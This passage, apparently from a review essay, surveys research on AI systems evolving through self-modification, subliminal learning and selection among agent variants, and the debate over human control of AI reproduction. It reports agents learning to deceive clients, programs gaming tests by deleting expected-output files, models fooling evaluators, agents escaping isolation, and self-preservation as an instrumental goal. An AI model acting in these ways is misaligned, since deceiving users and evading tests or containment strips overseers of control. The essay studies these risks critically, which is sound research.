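An agent could also teach itself to lie, which would be more worrying. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 jobs for which two agents competed. A client agent chose between them based on what they said, without seeing the private descriptions of their real abilities, costs and deadlines. After a session, a competing agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When those instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent with no change in its abilities, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

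The experiment gives little support to the paper's claims that deception emerged spontaneously and that it was evolutionarily stable, meaning that honest agents could not displace deceivers once deception was common. Before the agents rewrote their instructions, 84 to 94 per cent of sessions already contained a falsehood, depending on the model. The agents also rewrote their instructions only once, so there were no successive generations in which to test whether a strategy was stable.

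Gemini-2.5-Pro also won every bid when the researchers steered the rewriting towards truthful strategies, although about 40 per cent of the honesty-guided agents' turns still contained something deceptive. The paper's stronger evidence is that deception transferred better. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen's deliberately deceptive strategy won every time, while its honest one won 67 per cent. This is plausible because a bidder can exaggerate in any trade without knowing much about it, while an honest pitch needs real strengths to point to. If so, an agent that keeps whatever works across many different jobs could drift towards exaggeration even if honesty would have worked as well on each job. A longer experiment with real reputations at stake might show the opposite.

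### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also shape its successor through training data, which is much harder to inspect than a file of notes. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" with the same starting model on the small dataset that remained. The student was never given the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

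Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, which applies when the teacher and student start out identical. A simplified version goes like this. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's settings by a small step Δ. Let *J* describe how the model's answers to number prompts change when its settings change. The teacher's answers then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards those answers, its settings move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point the same way:

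Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument doesn't show how far the student moves, and it covers only small steps. It also fails if the student starts from different settings than the teacher did, because the two then have different versions of *J* and the product can be negative.

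Cloud's experiments showed no transfer through numbers between unrelated models, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose training histories they could compare in detail. They counted a student as affected only if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

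| What teacher and student shared | Students affected | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting settings, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting settings | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect mostly shrinks to a point or two. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random draws kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. So part of the signal is just how often each number appears, and a filter that searches the data for owls will still miss it.

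Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original model. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent ways it can change the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained the whole model, and that it depended heavily on the system prompt. They trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about animals when given the same prompt, 13.0 per cent with no system prompt, and 0.9 per cent with a prompt that called it Qwen.

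Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reject the "artifact" label in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They too found almost no effect after full fine-tuning, using 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when it was trained with the smallest possible add-on. But the effect returned when penalties kept a larger add-on's changes small, and also when more data was used. They conclude that the effect depends on how tightly training constrains the model, and that full fine-tuning needs far more examples to produce it. They also warn that questions that call for a one-word answer can miss most of the transfer, since many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but still put the teacher's favoured animal into stories.

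Other results support them. Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a small model under full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports it when researchers give the teacher its preference by changing its activations directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which training on the numbers creates a direction in the student's activations that closely matches the teacher's. The evidence now suggests that the effect is real but that changing the set-up can easily remove it.

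Most of this work studies harmless preferences for particular animals, such as owls. The concern is that models now write training data, filter it, label preferences and judge answers for other models, as Feng and colleagues point out. A developer who trains a new version on the output of an older, related model may well meet the condition under which transfer is strongest. Subliminal learning provides the inheritance that selection among variants requires, though by itself it has no target and is not an optimisation process.

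### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on trial and error instead. Its agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants, and keep the successful changes for later generations.

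The agents rewrite the program around a language model, including its tools and the steps it follows, but the model stays fixed. Each variant's score is how many problems it solves on standard programming tests. The agents decide how to change the program, but the researchers defined what counts as improvement when they chose the tests.

That arrangement is only as good as the test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* works through what happens when the test is slightly wrong, using a population that must split itself between two actions. Suppose action A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and action B the rest. The population grows fastest if 70 per cent of its members choose A. If a share *f* chooses A when the best share is *p*, the growth it loses in each generation is

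*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If the evaluator wrongly treats an even split as ideal, the agents converge on 50 per cent, and the formula gives a loss of 0.082, or about 8 per cent less growth in every generation. Generating and testing more variants makes the agents reach the even split sooner but does not reduce the loss. Real outcomes can eventually correct the error, because lineages that ignore the evaluator grow faster, but this can take a long time, and an AI developer would presumably not want to wait for an equivalent correction.

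### How much of the loop runs in AI laboratories

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous self-evolution was an aspiration rather than the norm. AI systems have since taken on more of the work of building their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

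The number needs careful interpretation because Anthropic produced it and, as the company notes, used its own models to make the ratings, which is a small instance of the loop the number is supposed to measure. If Claude rated Claude's work generously, the share would be too high, and a change in the rater could look like a change in the work. "Led" also includes work that people supervised, and a system can lead a project to make training faster without having any say in what the next model should value.

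### Where people still set the target

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the target by choosing the tests. They had less control over the target of the refund-granting agent, because they chose ratings as the feedback and the agent worked out for itself what the ratings meant. In self-training, the model also chooses the tasks, so people decide little more than the general subject and how answers are checked. Lin and colleagues note that the update rule *f* can itself be part of the agent. If an agent can rewrite the rule that decides which changes to keep, its developers may have chosen only the starting point.

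In practice, whether people keep control of the process seems to depend on what judges each new version. They keep some control as long as something outside the loop can reject a new version and its standard does not change along with the agent. If each version grades the next, people gradually lose that control, even if a person approves every release, because that person may be relying on a grade from a judge whose standard has also drifted.

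Much of this also happens in human institutions. Sales staff learn to exaggerate, and an office that handles only easy cases for a year may forget how to handle hard ones. If people did the work instead of AI, these processes would mostly slow down, but the subliminal route would stop. It is harder to find a human precedent for that route, since people don't pick up someone's taste in animals by copying out numbers that person wrote. A developer who read every line of the training data would find only numbers.

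## Selection among copies and variants of AI agents

A population of AI agents can change its behaviour even if no agent learns anything. Suppose a company runs twenty agents, shuts down those that lose money and replaces them with copies of those that make money. Each agent's behaviour never changes, but after a few months the population's average behaviour has changed. This is selection in the biologist's sense, which needs only variation, inheritance and unequal copying. No agent has to see any feedback for this to happen, as it would if it were rewriting its own instructions.

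### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price derived an equation for how copying changes the average of any trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes it as a starting point for thinking about AI. In slightly simplified notation, the equation is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E[*w*(*z*′ − *z*)] / *w̄*

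Here *z* is an agent's trait, such as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes per task, and *z*′ is the average trait among its copies. The number of copies it leaves in the next round is *w*, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. E is an average over all agents in the current round.

The average can change for two reasons. Agents with more of the trait may leave more copies than agents with less of it. The selection term, the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*), measures this effect. Copies may also differ from their originals, which the mutation term on the right measures.

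Suppose four agents pay for every token they write, so that those with the highest costs leave the fewest copies.

| Agent | Tokens per task | Accuracy | Exact copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 200 | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | 100 | 0.2 | 2 |

The next round contains one copy of B, one of C and two of D. Average token use falls from 250 to (300 + 200 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 175, a change of −75. The equation gives the same change. The covariance is the average of copies times tokens, 175, minus the average number of copies times the average number of tokens, 1 × 250, which equals −75. The mutation term is zero because the copies are exact.

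For accuracy, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, so average accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.35. It fell because the agents that wrote less were also less accurate, even though agents were not selected for accuracy. Biologists call such traits correlated traits. If the four accuracies had been 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, accuracy would not have been correlated with how much the agents wrote, and the same copying would have left average accuracy at 0.50.

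The mutation term can also outweigh selection. If the copying process adds 100 tokens to every copy, average token use rises from 250 to 275, even though the agent that uses the fewest tokens leaves the most copies. An observer who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that long answers help agents survive.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar process with real language models. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, all the agents answered the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

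In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the token market, each output token cost one unit and wrong answers carried no penalty, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that survivor's system prompt for the replacement. Claude was simply told to vary the prompt, for example by adding or removing constraints.

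Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about the payment rule, the agents' results or the risk of bankruptcy. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds. This rules out any deliberate strategy based on reviewing lost bids.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. The table gives the averages.

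| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In each market, the priced trait moved in the profitable direction. Accuracy also collapsed in the token market, although right and wrong answers earned the same amount. Language models multiply large numbers much better when they write out their working, and the agents that saved tokens tended to be the ones that skipped this step. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it comes from the model and not from the market.

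The token market was probably still changing when the runs ended. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was losing 60 units a round.

### What the rewriting did by itself

In the neutral condition, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other randomly chosen agents in every round. Prompts still varied and passed on their features, but none had an advantage. Any change in the average would have to come from chance or from how Claude rewrites prompts.

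Accuracy in the neutral runs rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and elaborate prompts may lead an agent to show its working.

The neutral runs suggest that selection caused only part of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the accuracy market. Final accuracy there was 27 points higher than in the neutral runs, a statistically significant difference. This may understate the effect of selection, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with two in the neutral runs, so the effects of rewriting had fewer chances to add up there. The extra tokens in the accuracy market may not be due to selection at all, since the difference from the neutral runs was not statistically significant.

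The token market gives the clearest evidence of selection, because selection and rewriting seem to have pushed in opposite directions. The mutation term probably favoured longer and more accurate answers there too, but selection more than cancelled this effect, and final accuracy was 57 points lower than in the neutral runs.

### Surviving lineages and their prompts

Each new prompt was a rewritten version of an older one, so the researchers could trace every agent back to one of the 20 founders. By the last round of the token market, an average of 1.3 founders still had descendants, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the neutral runs. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Random replacement also eliminates lineages, but no neutral run ended with just one.

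The prompts that survived are in ordinary English. Two from the token market contain the lines "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Prompts from the accuracy market include instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. A manager reviewing the token market's prompts one at a time might well approve them, since the published examples contain instructions to answer quickly but none to answer incorrectly.

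The experiment shows that selection can have this effect, but the researchers designed the conditions for it. They used one model and one kind of task, and after a pilot they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents did not trade or communicate with one another. Long multiplication also makes the link between tokens and accuracy unusually strong. An agent with a calculator could probably have been both brief and accurate, so charging for tokens would have done little harm.

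AI agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where someone checks it. Few customers, for example, would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this, but point out that in some fields nobody checks the work, or nobody can.

The researchers also did not disturb a population to see whether it would recover, which would be the most direct test of an optimisation process. The payment rule makes recovery likely, though. If someone added an agent that wrote 400 tokens per answer to the token market, the agent would lose 300 units each round and go bankrupt in its fourth round.

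### Agents that knew the rule

Selection can also favour behaviour that people would welcome. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which one agent gives away some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent that keeps its resources does better in the short run.

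No two agents met twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only if later partners took account of it. Before deciding, a donor saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents cooperated less when the researchers shortened this record to one round.

After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that are now old. Average wealth reliably grew over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o it declined slightly in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash several runs improved and then crashed.

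Even with Claude, only three of the five runs became cooperative. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a group is bound to end up uncooperative. If so, the process has two stable outcomes, and small differences at the start decide which one a group reaches. Five runs are too few to be sure of this.

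Unlike Pilgrim's agents, the agents in this experiment had been told the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive. New strategies therefore came partly from reasoning about how to win, so it is hard to tell how much of the change selection caused.

The experiment also had no neutral condition. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have risen among Claude agents and fallen among GPT-4o agents through the mutation term alone, even if it had no effect on survival. There are also some signs of selection, which favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's best run. But Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as weak.

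Useless features can also accumulate in strategies that do well. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies included a rule for the last 14 per cent of the game. The rule could never take effect, because the agents did not know how long the game would last.

In another version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Having this option made Claude's groups somewhat richer on average, although they hardly ever used it. Gemini's agents used the option in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

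### Users who copy one another

Users may copy each other by switching to whatever assistant works well for someone they know. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who did this. Each user had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and gave it either a selfish or a collective attitude. The models had already written hundreds of strategies for each attitude and turned them into short programs, which played the simulation's games.

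The three games each lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a fund, which doubles the money and shares it equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half its members contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which shrinks if too many of them take too much.

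After four games, each user compared results with one randomly chosen peer and might copy that peer's model and attitude. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of copying was

1 / (1 + e^−(peer's payoff − own payoff))

A user therefore copied an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible gap in success raised this only to 73 per cent. Occasional random switches prevented any option from disappearing for good. Willis and colleagues ran this process for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent, for the lowest total payoff the players could get, to 100 per cent, for the highest.

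| Game | Players per group | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did much worse. In the public goods game, this is partly because players get back less of what they contribute in a larger group. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/4 = 0.5 units in a group of four, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large.

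Willis and colleagues suggest another reason. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of users with a collective attitude, who may then do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users have that attitude, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four and practically never in groups of 64.

These results changed little when users played 16 games between comparisons instead of four. When users were more likely to copy successful peers, the collective attitude generally became rarer, and large groups still carried a greater risk of bad outcomes.

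The attitude a user chose did not always predict how the assistant behaved. When four players shared the common pool, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's selfish strategies were restrained enough in small groups to keep the resource in good condition.

In the large groups, users damaged the resource although none of them wanted that outcome. This is closer to a coordination failure than to a new optimisation process, because people managing their own affairs could also copy whichever neighbour took the most. The selfish attitude was also one of the researchers' original options, so imitation only had to spread it. The silent calculators, by contrast, emerged from a prompt that had no instruction to be brief.

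### Agents that design their descendants

An AI system that designs its own successor could change far more in one generation than a rewritten prompt does. Harris represents this possibility as a tree with no end. Each point on the tree is a program, and the branches from it lead to the programs it might design. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. If *y*(*t*) lists how much there is of each program in generation *t*, then

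*y*(*t* + 1) = *QF* *y*(*t*)

*F* multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness. *Q* then divides the result among the programs that program might design, in proportion to the probability of each. In this model, people control *F* but not *Q*.

DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a biological population can settle into a stable mix of variants around a good design. In the tree of programs, however, a descendant may have little in common with its parent, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program, so there is no reason to expect a steady state.

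The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved that selection without mutation never lowers average fitness. This follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. In the four-agent example, the average number of copies would rise from 1 to 1.5 in the next round if each copy left as many copies as its original had. But when successors differ greatly from their parents, the equation's mutation term can be large and negative, so average fitness can fall despite selection. It could fall for ever if each program designed only successors slightly worse than itself.

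A program's long-run success therefore depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's, but B's line is ahead by 4 to 3 after three generations and by 512 to 3 after ten. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

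The main result is that average fitness approaches the highest level any lineage can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. When a fitter design appears in a lineage, locked copies preserve it, whatever its other descendants are like, and these copies outgrow everything less fit. If fitness has no upper limit, badly designed programs can repeatedly become a large share of the population.

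Whether high fitness is good for people depends on what determines how much computing power a program receives. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If capability contributes at most 10 and deception at most 5, an honest program's fitness cannot exceed 10, but a deceptive program's can reach 15. Under the same two conditions, the population therefore moves towards maximum capability and maximum deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This could remove the advantage of fooling people, although programs might still find ways to exploit the tests.

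The argument assumes that deception always increases fitness and that programs pass it on independently of capability. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough to cancel that gain, the conclusion would not follow. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of code from different lineages, and programs that change their designs in response to what people do. Even maximum average fitness guarantees little when a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

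### From simulations to deployed agents

None of the three experiments involved agents in commercial use. The researchers supplied the variation, inheritance and unequal copying, so the results cannot show how often these occur together in real businesses, or how strong the resulting selection is.

Most companies have a reason to prefer agents that write fewer tokens, but a company choosing between prompts will usually consider the quality of the answers too. Its engineers also normally change a prompt for a purpose instead of asking for arbitrary variations. Real markets contain many different models, whereas Pilgrim's contained one.

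Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which AI systems degraded a shared resource. Programs collecting training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. This does not show selection, because there is no evidence that aggressive programs spread by displacing less aggressive ones.

Selection can also be slow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* simulates a population after a change in its environment, when only one member in 10,000 behaves in a way that suits the new conditions. With selection alone, the population needed about 145 generations to cut its loss of growth by 99 per cent. When the other members could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it needed 22 generations. When they also tried one new variant in each generation, it needed about 6.

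In that simulation, once agents can learn, learning causes most of the change because it removes the differences that selection acts on. Selection alone is therefore likely to matter most among agents that don't learn and are replaced often. 145 generations would take more than 70 years at a company that revises its prompts twice a year, but about six days in an automated system that replaces agents every hour.

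The general idea predates AI. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favour profitable firms even if nobody in them understands why their habits make money. If human clerks did the arithmetic and their employer kept only those who used the least paper, accuracy would probably suffer too. The process would be slower, because the employer could not copy a clerk and would have to train a new one, who would turn out differently. Some clerks would also notice that the answers were wrong.

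The token market is best seen as an old process that AI makes faster and more precise, although nobody in it was pursuing wrong answers. A large enough fine for mistakes would easily correct it by changing which prompts survive, but someone would first have to know that accuracy was falling. Pilgrim and colleagues chose token use and accuracy because the link between them was already well known. In a real market, the trait that gets worse may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

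## Whether humans still control how AI systems reproduce

In the simulated market for arithmetic, the researchers wrote the rule that decided which agents reproduced. Outside a simulation, competition between companies and governments may influence which AI systems spread more than any one person's choice does. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will favour systems that act against human interests. His critics reply that people still choose which systems to copy, much as they choose which dogs to breed.

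### Competition and selfish traits

Hendrycks first argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They inherit traits from one another, because developers reuse code, training data and designs, and one system may learn by imitating another. Some designs also spread more than others. He compares AI systems to web browsers. Chrome spread because people liked its features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

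The second step is that natural selection usually favours selfish traits. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps something to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the motive is selfish. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no malice, but it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat them both. An AI agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so the law-abiding agent may lose business. Over many rounds, companies would copy the agents with the weakest constraints, including some that deceive their overseers or are hard to switch off. A careful developer could not prevent this alone, because less careful competitors would win.

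This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. A system could do either without ever resisting anyone. So even if selection favours selfish AI in this sense, it may not favour AI that would resist being shut down.

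### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Yet many breeds are meek, because people often kill a dog that attacks them or stop it from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich classify a population by who controls its reproduction. It is domesticated if people decide which members leave offspring, and it becomes feral if it escapes that control and reproduces by itself. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

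Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, as some people have bred dogs to fight. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive, and raises the concern that submissive systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

Hendrycks can reply that a company under enough pressure has little real choice about what to select. Boudry and Friederich counter with the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for customers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers have an obvious interest in their own plane's safety, while much of the harm from an AI agent could fall on people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich also concede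 that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its engineers understand it less well.

They raise another possibility that fits neither category. An AI system that designed its own successors would no longer be domesticated, but it would choose with foresight, so selection would not be blind either. People could therefore lose control of how AI reproduces without natural selection playing much part.

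### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) draws almost the same distinction. It separates breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It contains short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Soon there were programs of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbouring program's code instead. Other programs later evolved to exploit these parasites.

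Tierra's parasites evolved without anyone setting a goal for them. In *The artificial life lesson*, adaptivesoftware contrasts them with the results of GenProg, a system that evolves programs and scores them with tests. In one case, the test for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another, the test compared a program's output with a stored file, and GenProg's program deleted the file. Breeders can therefore get results they never wanted, but they can at least rewrite the test, which wasn't possible in Tierra because it had none.

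Tierra's programs could not leave the simulation. Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests those agents have to pass. Most of the remaining dispute is about how much control such choices give people.

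### Many selectors

Anyone can download an open model, modify it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues argue that when users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions good at attacks.

Boudry answers that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and often without thinking about it. Dogs developed in many directions because breeders' tastes differed, and he thinks that differences among the people selecting AI systems likewise make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' own aims.

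That answer works well for traits that somebody wants, but less well for traits that spread unnoticed. In the market experiment, charging for each token led to wrong answers that nobody had asked for. Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases between deliberate breeding and blind selection. Differences in taste also don't cancel out a shared preference. Breeders of sheepdogs and lapdogs want different animals, but both may keep the puppies that do well on cheap food. If most buyers prefer AI agents that finish a job without asking permission, that trait could spread through very different products.

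### Ability and control

Müller and colleagues also find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. No one has ever bred an animal cleverer than its breeder, and farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the animal. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because they have more of it.

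Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample: developers have been improving them for decades, and they now far outplay the best humans, but they are no harder to control than before. He argues that a drive to survive or dominate arises only if somebody programs it or blind selection builds it over thousands of generations, and that it does not come with intelligence.

But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face could write code and use networks. They escaped their intended isolation without an evolved drive to survive, so greater ability can weaken control even without a new motive.

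Self-preservation may also arise as a means to some other end. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Almost any task gives an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off, if the system can understand that being off would prevent it from finishing. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative, but unless it fails completely, programming and blind selection are not the only possible sources of such behaviour.

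### Failures that tests miss

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a service used ten million times a day would have about ten such failures in that time.

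Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk, but says breeders have always worked this way. They selected dogs by looks and temperament for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as with new potato varieties, which Boudry and Friederich mention often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

The precedent shows that people can guide selection without understanding the mechanism, but rare failures are still hard to find. A bad potato variety also spreads only as fast as farmers can plant it, while a developer can give a flawed model to millions of users in a day.

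Tests become even less reliable if a model learns to mislead its testers. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Boudry adds that apparent deception in language models imitates human writing, and that deceiving people once a model is in use doesn't help it reproduce.

Before release, however, a model's success in tests affects whether developers copy it. If one version scores well partly because it misleads its testers, developers may choose it, even if the model had no selfish aim. Boudry is right that developers retrain models when they notice deception, but this selects only against deception they can detect. The result could resemble Harris's model, in which programs that fool their evaluators receive more computing power.

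### Containment, resistance and computer viruses

If AI agents started to evolve outside human control, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics promote resistant bacteria, and Boudry agrees.

Suppose a million such agents are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that makes them harder to find. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold. After two rounds, the campaign appears to be working because the population has fallen to about 12,500, but a fifth of those agents are now evasive. The evasive agents increase fivefold each round while the ordinary ones fall by nine tenths, so after six rounds there are more than 1.5 million agents, nearly all of them evasive. If agents could only double in number between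 clean-ups, the number of evasive ones would stay at 100. Slowing reproduction can therefore matter as much as finding the agents.

Boudry nevertheless expects an arms race that neither side wins. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and some alter their own code, but defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and he expects docile AI systems to help hunt down feral ones.

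Computer viruses are weaker evidence about software that evolves by itself than they seem. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most of them as a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without any source of mutations. People write the new versions, so the record mainly shows how well defenders cope with human attackers. Viruses that alter their own code usually do so to disguise themselves, whereas a capable AI agent might work out a new method of attack.

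The comparison with parasites has limits too. A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly may run out of hosts. Feral AI would need working computers and electricity, which gives people some protection as long as people, rather than AI, maintain them. Docile AI can help only if it stays docile and is roughly as capable as the agents it hunts.

### Danger without selfishness

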